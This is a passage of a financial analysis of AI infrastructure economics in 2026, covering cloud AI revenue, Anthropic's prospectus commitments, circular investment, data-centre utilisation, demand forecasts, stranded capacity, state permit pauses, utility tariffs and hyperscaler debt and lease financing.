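None of these cloud figures is purely AI revenue. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, calling sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Google did not say how much they contributed. A sold system brings in revenue once, while a rented one earns every year, so a quarter with large hardware sales makes future growth look easier than it is. Kurian said growth was very strong even without those sales.

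Google's revenue from products built on its AI models rose nearly 800% in the first quarter, according to AllInvestView's *Alphabet Inc. Earnings Recaps* (2026), but we can't calculate payback from that percentage without a starting figure. AI revenue is also hard to separate from other revenue, because AI customers buy ordinary services too. Kurian gave the example of AI agents, which need storage for their memories and databases to search.

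A rough estimate assumes that the three clouds' ordinary business would have grown by 20% without AI. That growth would account for about $14 billion of the $39 billion quarterly increase, leaving $25 billion from AI, or about $100 billion a year. Covering the AI part of the three companies' 2025 capex requires about $60 billion a year in revenue, including the cost of electricity, so AI demand appears to be enough. It isn't yet enough to cover the AI part of their 2026 capex, which requires about $115 billion a year, but most of that equipment has only recently started operating or has not yet arrived.

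### What Anthropic's accounts add

Part of the cloud companies' AI revenue comes from AI labs, which have to earn it from their own customers. Adding the labs' revenue to the clouds' would therefore count some of the same dollars twice.

Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed in October 2026 and since amended, lets outsiders follow this money. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, and Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that 58 cents of every dollar of that revenue went on computing and infrastructure. If labs were the clouds' only AI customers and all spent that share, they would need about $213 billion of revenue a year to supply the $124 billion that the AI part of 2026's capex requires. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. Many companies also pay the clouds directly for AI, so the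 labs don't have to supply the whole $124 billion.

Most of what Anthropic spends on computing is an investment in future models. Serving its customers cost only $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and the company spent several times that on research and development. This is good for its underlying business, because each answer it sells brings in far more than it costs to produce. It is less reassuring for cloud providers, because a company short of money can cut research much faster than it can stop serving customers.

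AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) also reports that Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third, largely because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. Anthropic paid that because it needed capacity at once, which supports the executives' claim that computing is scarce. But it also means that some of the strongest demand in the market comes from a customer that is roughly breaking even.

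### Contracts and who signed them

A cloud company's backlog is contracted revenue that it has not yet recognised. AWS's backlog rose from $200 billion in September 2025 to about $578 billion a year later. Google Cloud's was $155 billion in September 2025, and Alphabet's total backlog, most of it from Google Cloud, is now $567.7 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

In April, Alphabet expected just over half of a $462 billion backlog to become revenue within 24 months, according to MarketBeat's *Alphabet Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That is about $116 billion a year from contracts signed by the end of March, nearly Google Cloud's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Google Cloud could therefore roughly maintain its present revenue for two years without signing new contracts, provided its customers pay and it can deliver the capacity.

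A few customers account for much of this. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion, in addition to its $44.9 billion minimum at Microsoft. Sean explains that Anthropic must make up the difference if it spends less with Google or Amazon. The Amazon minimum equals 19% of AWS's backlog. OpenAI has also committed over $100 billion to Amazon, so if AWS counts both contracts in full, the two labs account for more than a third of its backlog. Oracle depends on OpenAI even more. S&P Global reported in 2025 that Oracle's backlog had more than tripled to $455 billion, largely because of AI companies, including a commitment from OpenAI worth $60 billion a year. That yearly amount is nearly as large as Anthropic's entire revenue.

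Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments in November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, up from $518 billion in its draft prospectus. AdValorem notes that about $213.8 billion of this is in deals that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions still to be met. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments.

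Anthropic has $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the $69.8 billion it owes in the 12 months to September 2027. Later payments will be harder to cover. Anthropic expects nearly half of the $895.4 billion to fall due before the end of 2030, which leaves roughly $115 billion a year from late 2027. If computing still took 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need to bring in about $200 billion a year to cover that, three times what it does now.

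About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. To meet its commitments, Anthropic "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", according to its prospectus, as quoted by Kahn. Its contracts with cloud companies run for up to a decade, but its ability to pay those companies depends on thousands of customers who can leave much sooner.

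### When suppliers fund their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have bought or agreed to buy stakes in Anthropic, and they also sell it computing. Critics call this circular funding. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the cloud company's computing, which costs $3 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $5 billion of revenue and a $2 billion profit. In cash, it has spent $3 billion and received shares in the lab. If the lab finds enough paying customers, the shares may be worth far more than $3 billion. If it doesn't, the cloud company has lost $3 billion on a sale it reported as profitable.

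Circular funding is therefore harmless unless the lab needed it to pay its bills, in which case it is misleading. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argued in March 2026 that the arrangement removes any pressure on labs to economise, because an investor that sells computing wants them to buy more of it.

Anthropic's record fits that argument poorly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. Its customers have therefore paid nearly all of its cloud bills so far.

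The suppliers' investments are also small compared with the contracts. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists another $5 billion in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more if the companies meet certain milestones. Even the full $33 billion would be 30% of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, about 11% of what Anthropic must pay it. Customers or other investors will have to provide the rest.

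The risk grows if revenue stops keeping up with the commitments. Anthropic would then need to raise money to pay for computing, perhaps from the same suppliers, and a fall in its prospects would reduce both the cloud companies' sales and the value of their stakes in Anthropic. Amazon's stake was worth $60.6 billion on paper in February 2026. Such gains can reverse quickly. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion across all its shareholdings in the third quarter, after gaining $10.7 billion a year before, while Google Cloud had its best quarter ever.

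A newer deal is closer to the troubling case. Alphabet's backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture that will offer TPU computing to others and in which Google holds a minority stake. Crux's ability to pay probably depends on finding customers.

### Full sites that are half idle

Utilisation figures can mislead in both directions, depending on whether they refer to powered, rented or busy capacity.

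The companies announce how much power they add, but not what share of their machines has no power. Andy Jassy said in late 2025 that AWS had added 3.8 gigawatts in 12 months. Power and finished buildings are now the main limits on sales, so nearly all the powered capacity has a customer.

Paying demand is easiest to observe when capacity is rented. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) puts Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1 at about $1.25 billion a month for some 300 megawatts. That is about $5.70 an hour per H100 equivalent, more than twice the rate on a one-year lease in March 2026. At Bernstein's costs, a site of that size would need less than $4 billion a year in revenue to pay for itself, and this one brings in $15 billion. But Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, so the owner has no assurance that this income will last.

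Rented machines can still be poorly used. St. Amant and colleagues at Microsoft examined one peak hour of real traffic from users of AI models in one region. Some requests contain a short question and others an entire library of code, and long requests delay the short ones behind them. When the researchers sent short, medium and long requests to separate groups of machines, the same traffic needed about half as many GPUs. The machines for short requests handled 14 times as many requests at once as the machines for long ones.

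So a service can seem full at its busiest hour and still have room for twice the work. Matsuoka cites another study in which the cost of producing a million tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how steadily requests arrived. A cloud company that rents machines by the hour earns the same however well its customer uses them. If it sells answers instead, it bears the cost of idle time but keeps the gain from better software, which also reduces the number of machines it needs to buy.

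### Whether cheaper computing brings in more money

If the price of AI halves, total spending rises only if use more than doubles. The number of tokens Google processes each month rose nearly sevenfold in the year to May 2026, and its revenue from products built on AI models grew almost ninefold in the year to the first quarter. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tokens include free search summaries, but neither is a sign that price cuts are shrinking the market.

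Business customers have also spent more. Those who used Google's Gemini Enterprise in the third quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending a year later, Kurian said. Models improved greatly over that year, so some of the increase was for better AI and would have happened even if prices had not changed.

Expensive models have also kept their customers. In late May 2026, Anthropic earned about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, with 11% of the tokens. But the share of requests going to models priced under a dollar per million input tokens reportedly rose from 18% in January to 41% in June. Matsuoka also cites a survey in which about 60% of companies said they were limiting their AI spending. Some companies are moving work to their own hardware, so total use can keep growing without adding to data centres' revenue.

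Total spending has therefore risen as computing got cheaper, though the evidence still comes only from a period of shortage.

### How fast demand has to grow

Satoshi Matsuoka, who heads a Japanese supercomputing centre, calculated in July 2026 how much growth the announced building plans require. He expects installed capacity to grow about 2.6-fold by 2029. He measures demand by the data that chips must move through memory, since this limits how fast they can produce tokens. Software improvements reduce the amount of data moved per token every year.

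| Yearly fall in data moved per token | Yearly growth in tokens needed | Growth net of efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 1.6-fold | about 36% |
| 30% (central case) | 1.9-fold | about 33% |
| 45% | 2.4-fold | about 32% |

In every case, demand after efficiency gains has to grow by about a third a year. If token use grows only 1.5-fold a year in the central case, 45% of the capacity is in use by 2029. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, demand exceeds capacity throughout.

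Reported growth is far above this, at four to seven times a year, but Matsuoka thinks the reported figures overstate demand. Some tokens come from search engine summaries that nobody requested, and some from AI agents rereading the same material. Companies also tend to publish token counts only when they look impressive. Allowing for this, he estimates underlying growth at two to three times a year, which is at or a little above the threshold. That estimate is his judgement, as he did not measure how far to reduce the reported figures. He assigns a 25% probability to a crash in which demand falls short.

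He also argues that customers began economising on tokens in the spring of 2026, so older growth rates may no longer apply, and he wanted two quarters of new data before deciding. The third quarter was the first of these. Google Cloud's growth sped up, contrary to his concern, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's and expects growth to pick up again.

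Morgan Stanley is more confident. MacCarthy reports its forecast that supply will fall about a tenth short of demand in 2027 and a fifth short in 2028. In Matsuoka's downside case, demand peaks around 2028 and less than 60% of capacity is in use by 2030. Even that case has no large surplus until 2029, so a tight market in 2027 wouldn't show which forecast is right. It would mainly encourage companies to order capacity that opens in 2028 and 2029, the years Matsuoka considers most exposed.

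### When labs hold back their models

Demand also depends on the labs continuing to train and sell new models, and in 2026 both were interrupted or delayed. In June, a US government directive suspended a new frontier model days after its launch, which Matsuoka treats as a warning that governments can cut off the most profitable products. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks and holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

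Short pauses cost the cloud companies very little, because Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can move the chips to other research or to customers. A year-long pause would cost them more, because research takes most of Anthropic's computing and it could drop its short-term rentals first.

A long halt to releases would do more damage than a halt to training. Leading models lose ground to newer ones within weeks, so a lab that stopped releasing models alone would lose customers to its rivals. If every lab stopped, they might keep their customers and prices for longer, and they could serve existing models without new training runs. But Anthropic would then have to triple its revenue with models that its customers already have.

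## Capacity that cannot be powered, finished or reused

Even when demand is strong, a campus earns nothing until it has power, a finished building, computers and a customer. In 2025 and 2026, each of these was in short supply for some builders. Capacity is stranded when it can't earn back its cost because it lacks power, customers or another use. A delay doesn't always strand it. Waiting a year uses up perhaps one twenty-fifth of a building's life but a sixth of an accelerator's, even on the six-year life that companies assume in their accounts.

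### Chips waiting for electricity

The best-documented case is Amazon's. The Chinese financial news article *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* (龙玥, 2026) summarises a Business Insider report based on internal documents and a recording of a staff meeting. AWS was keeping Nvidia GB300 racks, the generation before Rubin, in warehouses because the data centres meant to receive them had floor space but not enough power. Amazon expected about $5 billion of these racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that.

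Amazon used to pay for server racks after installing them. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership before they reach the data centre, reportedly so that competitors can't get them first. It therefore pays well before the racks can earn anything. An Amazon spokesperson called it "best practice" to keep hardware near a site until the power is ready. Some waiting is unavoidable because permits, cooling, construction and computers run on separate schedules. Sterling (2026), in *Bubble or Boom?*, notes that Amazon hasn't disclosed how many racks are in storage or how long they have waited.

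At the expected pace, Amazon would take in about $17 billion of racks this way between August and December, or 8% of its 2026 capex forecast. Some of those will already be running, so this is a rough upper limit on the value of idle racks. If each accelerator costs $50,000 and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, $3 billion of racks a month needs about 120 megawatts of new power each month. AWS was adding more than 300 megawatts a month in 2025. Delays at one or two large sites could therefore explain all the idle racks.

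Waiting is still expensive. A billion dollars buys 20,000 of these accelerators. Rented 70% of the time at $5.30 an hour each, they would earn about $300 million in six months after electricity costs. If newer chips replace them on the same date either way, keeping them in a warehouse for six months loses that income, nearly a third of the purchase price. In a well-supplied market, where rents only just covered costs, the loss would be closer to $130 million.

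Amazon expects the shortage of power to persist and demand to exceed its capacity in 2027, although Prasad Kalyanaraman, who oversees AI infrastructure at AWS, said he had promised Andy Jassy in 2023 that the capacity crunch would be over by then. The company is paying for workers' housing in West Texas because plumbers and electricians are scarce there. Morgan Stanley, which Sterling cites, expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028. Building a private gas plant to avoid relying on the grid would also be slow, since *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the wait for a new turbine at five to seven years.

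### Buildings that open late or never open

Microsoft's delay in October 2026 was cheaper for the company because it hadn't yet paid for most of the missing capacity. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026) reports that contracts for GPU computing from outside suppliers slipped into the first half of 2027, and that the suppliers may be neoclouds. Microsoft lost some sales, but the suppliers have the unfinished sites.

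Such a gap is large at IREN, a neocloud with a big Microsoft contract. The company moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised AI revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Its AI cloud earned $200 million in the latest quarter, or $800 million annualised, about a fifth of the target. Microsoft is also reviewing its relationships with specialist AI clouds.

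Outright cancellations look much bigger, but a cancelled project's announced value is mostly money that nobody has spent. MacCarthy cites a count by the news site Heatmap of $260 billion of data centre projects cancelled in 2026, more than a third of what the four hyperscalers expect to spend this year. At Bernstein's $39.5 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would pay for between six and seven gigawatts. If the announced budgets left out the computers, the cancelled capacity would be about 20 gigawatts.

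Stopping a project early seems to cost little. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that an audit of data centres in Texas could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (reported in Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about $300 million per gigawatt, less than 1% of the price of a finished campus. By contrast, an investor who wants a 10% annual return loses about $1.3 billion for each year that a finished gigawatt site stands without computers, and about $4 billion if it is full of computers that can't run.

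### What the states have stopped

Texas and New York have frozen approvals for new AI data centres, a narrower measure than the halt to construction that MacCarthy describes.

On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state. No project may move forward until the audit is complete, and ERCOT must refuse to connect any that doesn't comply, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). In September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until that audit and another on water use are finished, according to Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026).

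The August order didn't ban construction, though, and *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026) notes that it didn't automatically affect existing sites or projects outside ERCOT's grid. About 300 large projects faced delay, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). State regulators let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). ERCOT aimed to file its audit report on 10 December, and the grid study that the large projects need is due in April 2027.

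The order that New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July pauses state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more while the state studies their effects. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the order has no fixed end date, although Hochul has spoken of about a year. The order exempts applications that were complete by 14 July, and sites mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or certain research. Projects that need only local permits can go ahead. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the halted projects at $10 billion, which would pay for about a quarter of a one-gigawatt campus, or four-fifths of one without its computers. New York's grid operator had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts, so most of those projects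 were probably a long way from construction.

MacCarthy adds that Pennsylvania and Oregon have imposed new limits, but he mentions them too briefly to make clear whether they restrict building or just change who pays for the grid. More states may follow. Legislators across the country have filed more than 300 bills on data centres, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026).

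### Tenants who withdraw

A finished site can also lose its customer. In early 2025, the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had given up leases and plans for about two gigawatts of data centres in the United States and Europe. Google and Meta took over some of that space. When every large company is short of capacity, a landlord whose tenant leaves loses a few months and pays some legal fees.

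Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips, which covers about 70 megawatts at roughly 1.4 kilowatts a chip. This is a harder test of whether capacity can be reused, because rents for some Nvidia chips have fallen since October. SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else or replace them with newer ones that earn more from the same electricity. Its power connection would hold its value better than the chips.

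Delays can cause withdrawals because many leases let the tenant leave if the site isn't ready by an agreed date. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advises companies whose commitments depend on ERCOT's timetable to check their termination clauses and the clauses that excuse a party for events outside its control. A developer could therefore lose its tenant because of an audit it did not cause.

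### Requests for power that nobody will use

Electricity companies have the reverse problem, because some customers request power and never connect. In August, ERCOT had requests for over 474 gigawatts of new connections, about 90% of it for data centres. The total is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* puts the queue at 226 gigawatts around the start of the year and reports that many requests come from hyperscalers comparing several sites.

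Duplicate requests arise for the same reason as duplicate orders for computing. If a company doesn't know which of four utilities can connect its campus first, it loses almost nothing by asking all four, while asking only one could delay it by a year. Speculators also file requests, hoping to sell a site with a connection already arranged. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that a company only had to fill in an information form to join the Texas queue.

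ERCOT now studies projects in groups and screens them for land and financing. In slides published in August, ERCOT (2026) counted about 205 gigawatts eligible for the first group and left out 315 projects that had no qualifying study. The screening removes more than half the queue, but the rest is still over twice the state's record demand and far more than Texas will connect this decade.

A utility that believes every request for power will build substations and lines for customers who don't exist, and its other customers will pay for them. If it believes too few, real data centres will wait for power. Clear cases of overbuilding are hard to find in the AI boom so far, probably because utilities are still building most of the equipment. In an earlier case, Wisconsin regulators approved new power lines in 2018 for an enormous Foxconn screen factory in Mount Pleasant, but Foxconn built only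 a small part of it. Microsoft later put its Fairwater data centre campus on land set aside for the factory, so a large electricity user did arrive, but years late.

Crosier and colleagues model an investor who decides how fast to build power plants without knowing how many data centres will appear. Each new plant lowers the price of electricity, which reduces the income from plants the investor already owns. This discourages building, and uncertain demand discourages it further, so building can stop while demand is still growing. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states, raised its forecast of demand for 2028–29 by about two gigawatts, yet its July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.5 gigawatts of new supply for that year. Phantom requests may therefore be worsening the real power shortage by making forecasts harder to trust.

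#### Making customers pay for what they asked for

Utilities have begun to charge for uncertainty. A deposit makes each extra request cost something, and a minimum payment makes a customer pay for most of the capacity it reserved even if it uses little. Ohio's regulator approved a tariff of this kind in July 2025 for AEP Ohio, whose territory includes Columbus. It applies to new data centres above 25 megawatts:

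- The customer pays for at least 85% of the capacity it signed up for, whatever it uses.
- The obligation runs for up to 12 years, including a four-year period in which the site builds up its demand.
- The customer has to show that it can afford this, and pays an exit fee if it cancels the project.

A company that reserved 500 megawatts from AEP Ohio but used only 100 would pay as if it had used 425. AEP Ohio said that data centres' requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, so companies gave up more than half of the capacity they had requested rather than commit to paying for it.

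The tariff moves most of the loss to the data centre's owner, who knows much more than the utility about whether customers will come. Households still carry some of the risk, because power lines last for decades, while the minimum payments end after 12 years and depend on the company that signed being able to pay. In June, Abbott told Texas regulators to make data centres pay in full for the grid equipment they need, and the stated aim of New York's pause is the same.

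The tariff makes an empty campus more expensive for its owner, who has to pay for unused power lines on top of the wasted building.

### What another user could take over

The value lost when a campus fails depends on who wants to use it next. The table uses Bernstein's costs for a gigawatt of Rubin capacity. Its judgements about reuse are approximate because few large AI campuses have changed hands so far.

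| Part of the campus | Cost, in billions of dollars | Use to another AI company | Use for ordinary cloud computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land and buildings | 4.5 | High | Limited by floor space |
| Power equipment | 3.2 | High | Good, but most would sit unused |
| Cooling | 1.8 | High if the new racks are similar | Outdoor plant only |
| Other mechanical and electrical work | 3.2 | Fairly high | Partial |
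| Computing hardware | 26.8 | Depends on chip rents | Very low |

The grid connection may be worth more than it cost, because a buyer gets it without joining a queue. IREN mined Bitcoin before it moved into AI, and its land and power connections were more useful in the new business than its mining machines. But an owner can't always keep a connection in reserve. AWS's internal "Secured Power at Risk" dashboard tracks, among other things, agreements under which AWS loses its share of the grid if a project misses its milestones.

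Computers are the easiest part of a data centre to move. Amazon can send its stored racks to any site with enough power and liquid cooling, and its main loss is the fall in their value while in storage. The racks are of little use for ordinary cloud work, though, because accelerators run databases and websites poorly.

Dense AI halls are also a bad fit for ordinary servers. A Rubin rack draws about 220 kilowatts, while a typical rack of ordinary servers draws around 10. If the owner of a gigawatt campus replaced all 3,557 Rubin racks with ordinary ones, the new racks would use about 36 megawatts, less than 5% of the power available for racks. Even three ordinary racks for every one removed would use only about 14%. To use all the power, the owner would need 22 times as many rack positions, and so many more buildings. The owner would also have to add air cooling, since most ordinary servers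 aren't built for liquid cooling.

Many of the new sites are also in the wrong places for ordinary cloud services. Cloud companies usually put a region's data centres within about 100 kilometres of each other so that customers can keep live copies of their data in several buildings. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres of fibre and back, and a database that confirms every change at both ends would wait that long each time. This delay matters little for AI training, AI answers that take several seconds to produce, or overnight jobs such as processing archives. A remote campus with good fibre could do all of these, but only the AI work would need anything like a gigawatt.

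The owner of a failed AI campus mostly has to hope that another AI company will take the space, and in a glut few would be looking. The building and the connection could sit idle until demand recovered, but the computers would not stay useful for long.

### Whether delays prevent a glut

Racks stored in warehouses also reduce the supply available to customers. An index of short-notice rents for Nvidia's B200, followed by Goldman Sachs, stood at $6.01 an hour in mid-October, close to its March record and 40% above its January low. Amazon was losing money on its idle racks, but it and other owners were charging more for working ones because of the shortage.

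In the earlier example of a shortage that becomes a surplus, capacity rose from 100 units to 347 but demand reached only 235, so customers rented 68% of it. If a third of the new sites had opened a year late, capacity would have been 265 units, customers would have rented 89% of it, and prices would probably have held.

But builders in the example kept ordering during the shortage, and a year later the late sites and the newer ones would all be running. Capacity would be about 485 units and demand 329, so the rented share would again be 68%. The delay would have postponed the glut by a year, and the high prices in between might have encouraged still more orders. If the builders had cancelled that third instead, 82% of capacity would be rented.

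The Texas pause could do more than Amazon's power shortage to prevent a surplus. It mostly affects projects that were still waiting for a grid study. Few of these could have opened before 2028, so the pause slows sites due in the years Satoshi Matsuoka considers most exposed to falling demand. Their developers have spent little and can still cancel at little cost. The pause won't do much to limit growth in 2027, when SemiAnalysis, which MacCarthy cites, still expects capacity to double.

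Amazon has already paid for its stored racks, so it will switch them on as soon as it has the power, whatever rents are by then. Many will start running in 2027, alongside the newer Rubin machines.

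## Who carries the loss if returns fall short

Amazon can afford to leave racks in a warehouse because its other businesses bring in cash, but the hyperscalers are now spending nearly all the cash they generate. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. About 60% of that fall came in the last three months. Only Microsoft had cash left over in the third quarter, and its $18.6 billion was about 27% less than a year before, according to *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (罗, 2026).

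S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that these four, Oracle and SpaceX will all spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Amy Hood is more hopeful about Microsoft, at least for the year to June 2027. S&P's recovery forecast assumes that revenue growth speeds up and capex growth slows from 2028. If that happens later, the companies will need outside funding for longer.

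### Borrowing, and promising to pay later

Microsoft raised $25 billion in debt in the autumn, and Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of new shares (Ma, 2026, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*). Debt now funds about a third of AI capex (Mills, 2026, *Banks are pulling back*).

Their promises to pay later are much larger. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of obligations, largely leases that haven't started, add up to more than five times its 2026 capex budget. Moody's counted $969 billion of future lease payments at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at the end of 2025 (*Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, 2026). Leases that had not begun made up $662 billion of that total, up from $231 billion a year earlier. Companies leave such leases off the balance sheet until they begin. The $662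 billion was 13% more than the five companies' entire debt as Moody's measures it. Leasing saves cash at the start, but a company can't sell a building it rents or borrow against it.

Some purchase commitments cost money only when the market is weak. Meta reported in its accounts for the first quarter of 2026 that it may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, less whatever the provider sells to other customers. In a shortage the provider could sell all of it elsewhere and Meta would owe nothing, but in a glut Meta could owe the full amount, just when it is most likely to have spare capacity of its own.

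### How Meta rents a campus it partly owns

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a company can control a site without recording most of its cost as debt. The steps below are based on Meta's accounts and its announcement of the deal (Meta, 2025).

1. **Ownership.** In October 2025 Meta put land and unfinished buildings into a new joint venture. Funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, paid in about $7 billion for 80% of it. Meta kept 20% and received about $3 billion in cash.
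2. **Borrowing.** Outside investors bought $27 billion of bonds, and Meta is not the borrower. Funds managed by PIMCO, a large bond investor, bought the most, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), which advised them.
3. **Building.** Meta manages the construction. The two owners share the cost of about $27 billion for buildings, power, cooling and connections. This doesn't include the computers.
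4. **Leasing.** Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029, for four years at first and up to 20 if it keeps renewing. The first four years cost $12.3 billion, or about 11% of the building cost each year.
5. **Leaving.** If Meta goes within the first 16 years, it may have to pay the venture under a residual value guarantee, a promise that the campus will still be worth an agreed amount. That amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

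Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed amount has fallen to $25 billion, and the campus is worth only $10 billion to anyone else. If the contract's other conditions are met, Meta pays the $15 billion difference. It will then have spent about $27 billion on four years' use of the buildings, and the venture will have $15 billion in cash and a campus worth $10 billion. Most of the loss falls on Meta's shareholders. The bondholders are at risk mainly if Meta can't pay, if the conditions aren't met, or if the campus loses its value after the guarantee ends.

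Meta puts its maximum exposure to the project at $46 billion, 1.7 times the building cost. This includes the guarantee, the first four years' rent, Meta's stake and the money it still has to contribute. Meta couldn't lose quite that much, because the guarantee shrinks over time.

Little of this appears as a liability on Meta's balance sheet. American rules require a company to include a venture in its own accounts if it controls the decisions that matter most to the venture's results. Meta judged that these are the decisions about finding new tenants and selling the buildings, which it doesn't control. The rules also require Meta to count rent after the first four years only if renewal is "reasonably certain", and the guarantee only if a payment is "probable". Meta can honestly say that neither condition is met. But Meta will either stay and pay more rent or leave and risk paying on the guarantee,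 so Moody's says it may add an amount of its own to Meta's debt.

The Texas project works the same way. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso due to open in 2028, according to Meta (2026). The site will cost about $14 billion excluding computers, close to Bernstein's figure of $12.7 billion for a typical gigawatt. Meta's guarantee starts at about $13 billion, and $12.5 billion of debt helps fund BlackRock's share.

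Investors wanted a higher yield on the Texas bonds than on the earlier Louisiana bonds. The Louisiana bonds yielded 6.58% when they were sold (Fortune, 2025), already close to the rates risky companies pay, although S&P had rated them A+. For Texas, investors wanted more than 7%, according to Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026), which attributes the increase to worries about single projects and the number of similar deals. The article doesn't compare the yields with those on government bonds, so part of the increase may come from a general rise in interest rates.

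Capacity also raises the concern that the bonds run as late as 2049 while chips last three to five years. That comparison is a little unfair, because the bonds paid for buildings and Meta will bear the cost of replacing the computers. A more serious mismatch is that the bonds last over 20 years but the lease commits Meta for only four. Investors accept this mismatch because of the guarantee.

These ventures cover a small part of what Meta builds. Their combined cost of $41 billion, spread over several years, is less than a third of Meta's 2026 capital spending budget, and Meta alone owns the expansion that will take the Louisiana campus to five gigawatts, according to Quartz (2026).

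### Who could absorb a loss

The table gives Moody's credit ratings from February 2026, on a scale where Aaa is the highest. Oracle's rating, Baa2, is two steps above junk, the grade for borrowers with a substantial risk of default.

| Company | Rating | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Aaa | $18.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Alphabet | Aa2 | −$9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
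| Meta | Aa3 | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon | A1 | −$42.4 billion in the year to September 2026 |
| Oracle | Baa2 | About −$42 billion in the year to May 2027 (S&P forecast) |

At the end of October S&P warned that it might cut Meta's credit rating within two years, because Meta has fewer ways than its rivals to earn money from AI. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reports that S&P expects Meta's capex to pass $225 billion in 2027 and its debt, by the agency's measure, to rise from about 0.1 times yearly earnings to more than one. That is still low, and a one-step cut would leave Meta's rating well above junk.

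#### Oracle

Oracle has much less room to absorb a shortfall. S&P lowered Oracle's rating to one step above junk in mid-2026 and admitted that it had underestimated how much the company would need to invest, PPC Land reports. The agency had expected capital spending of $60 billion in the year to May 2027, but Oracle then said it would be $90 billion to $95 billion.

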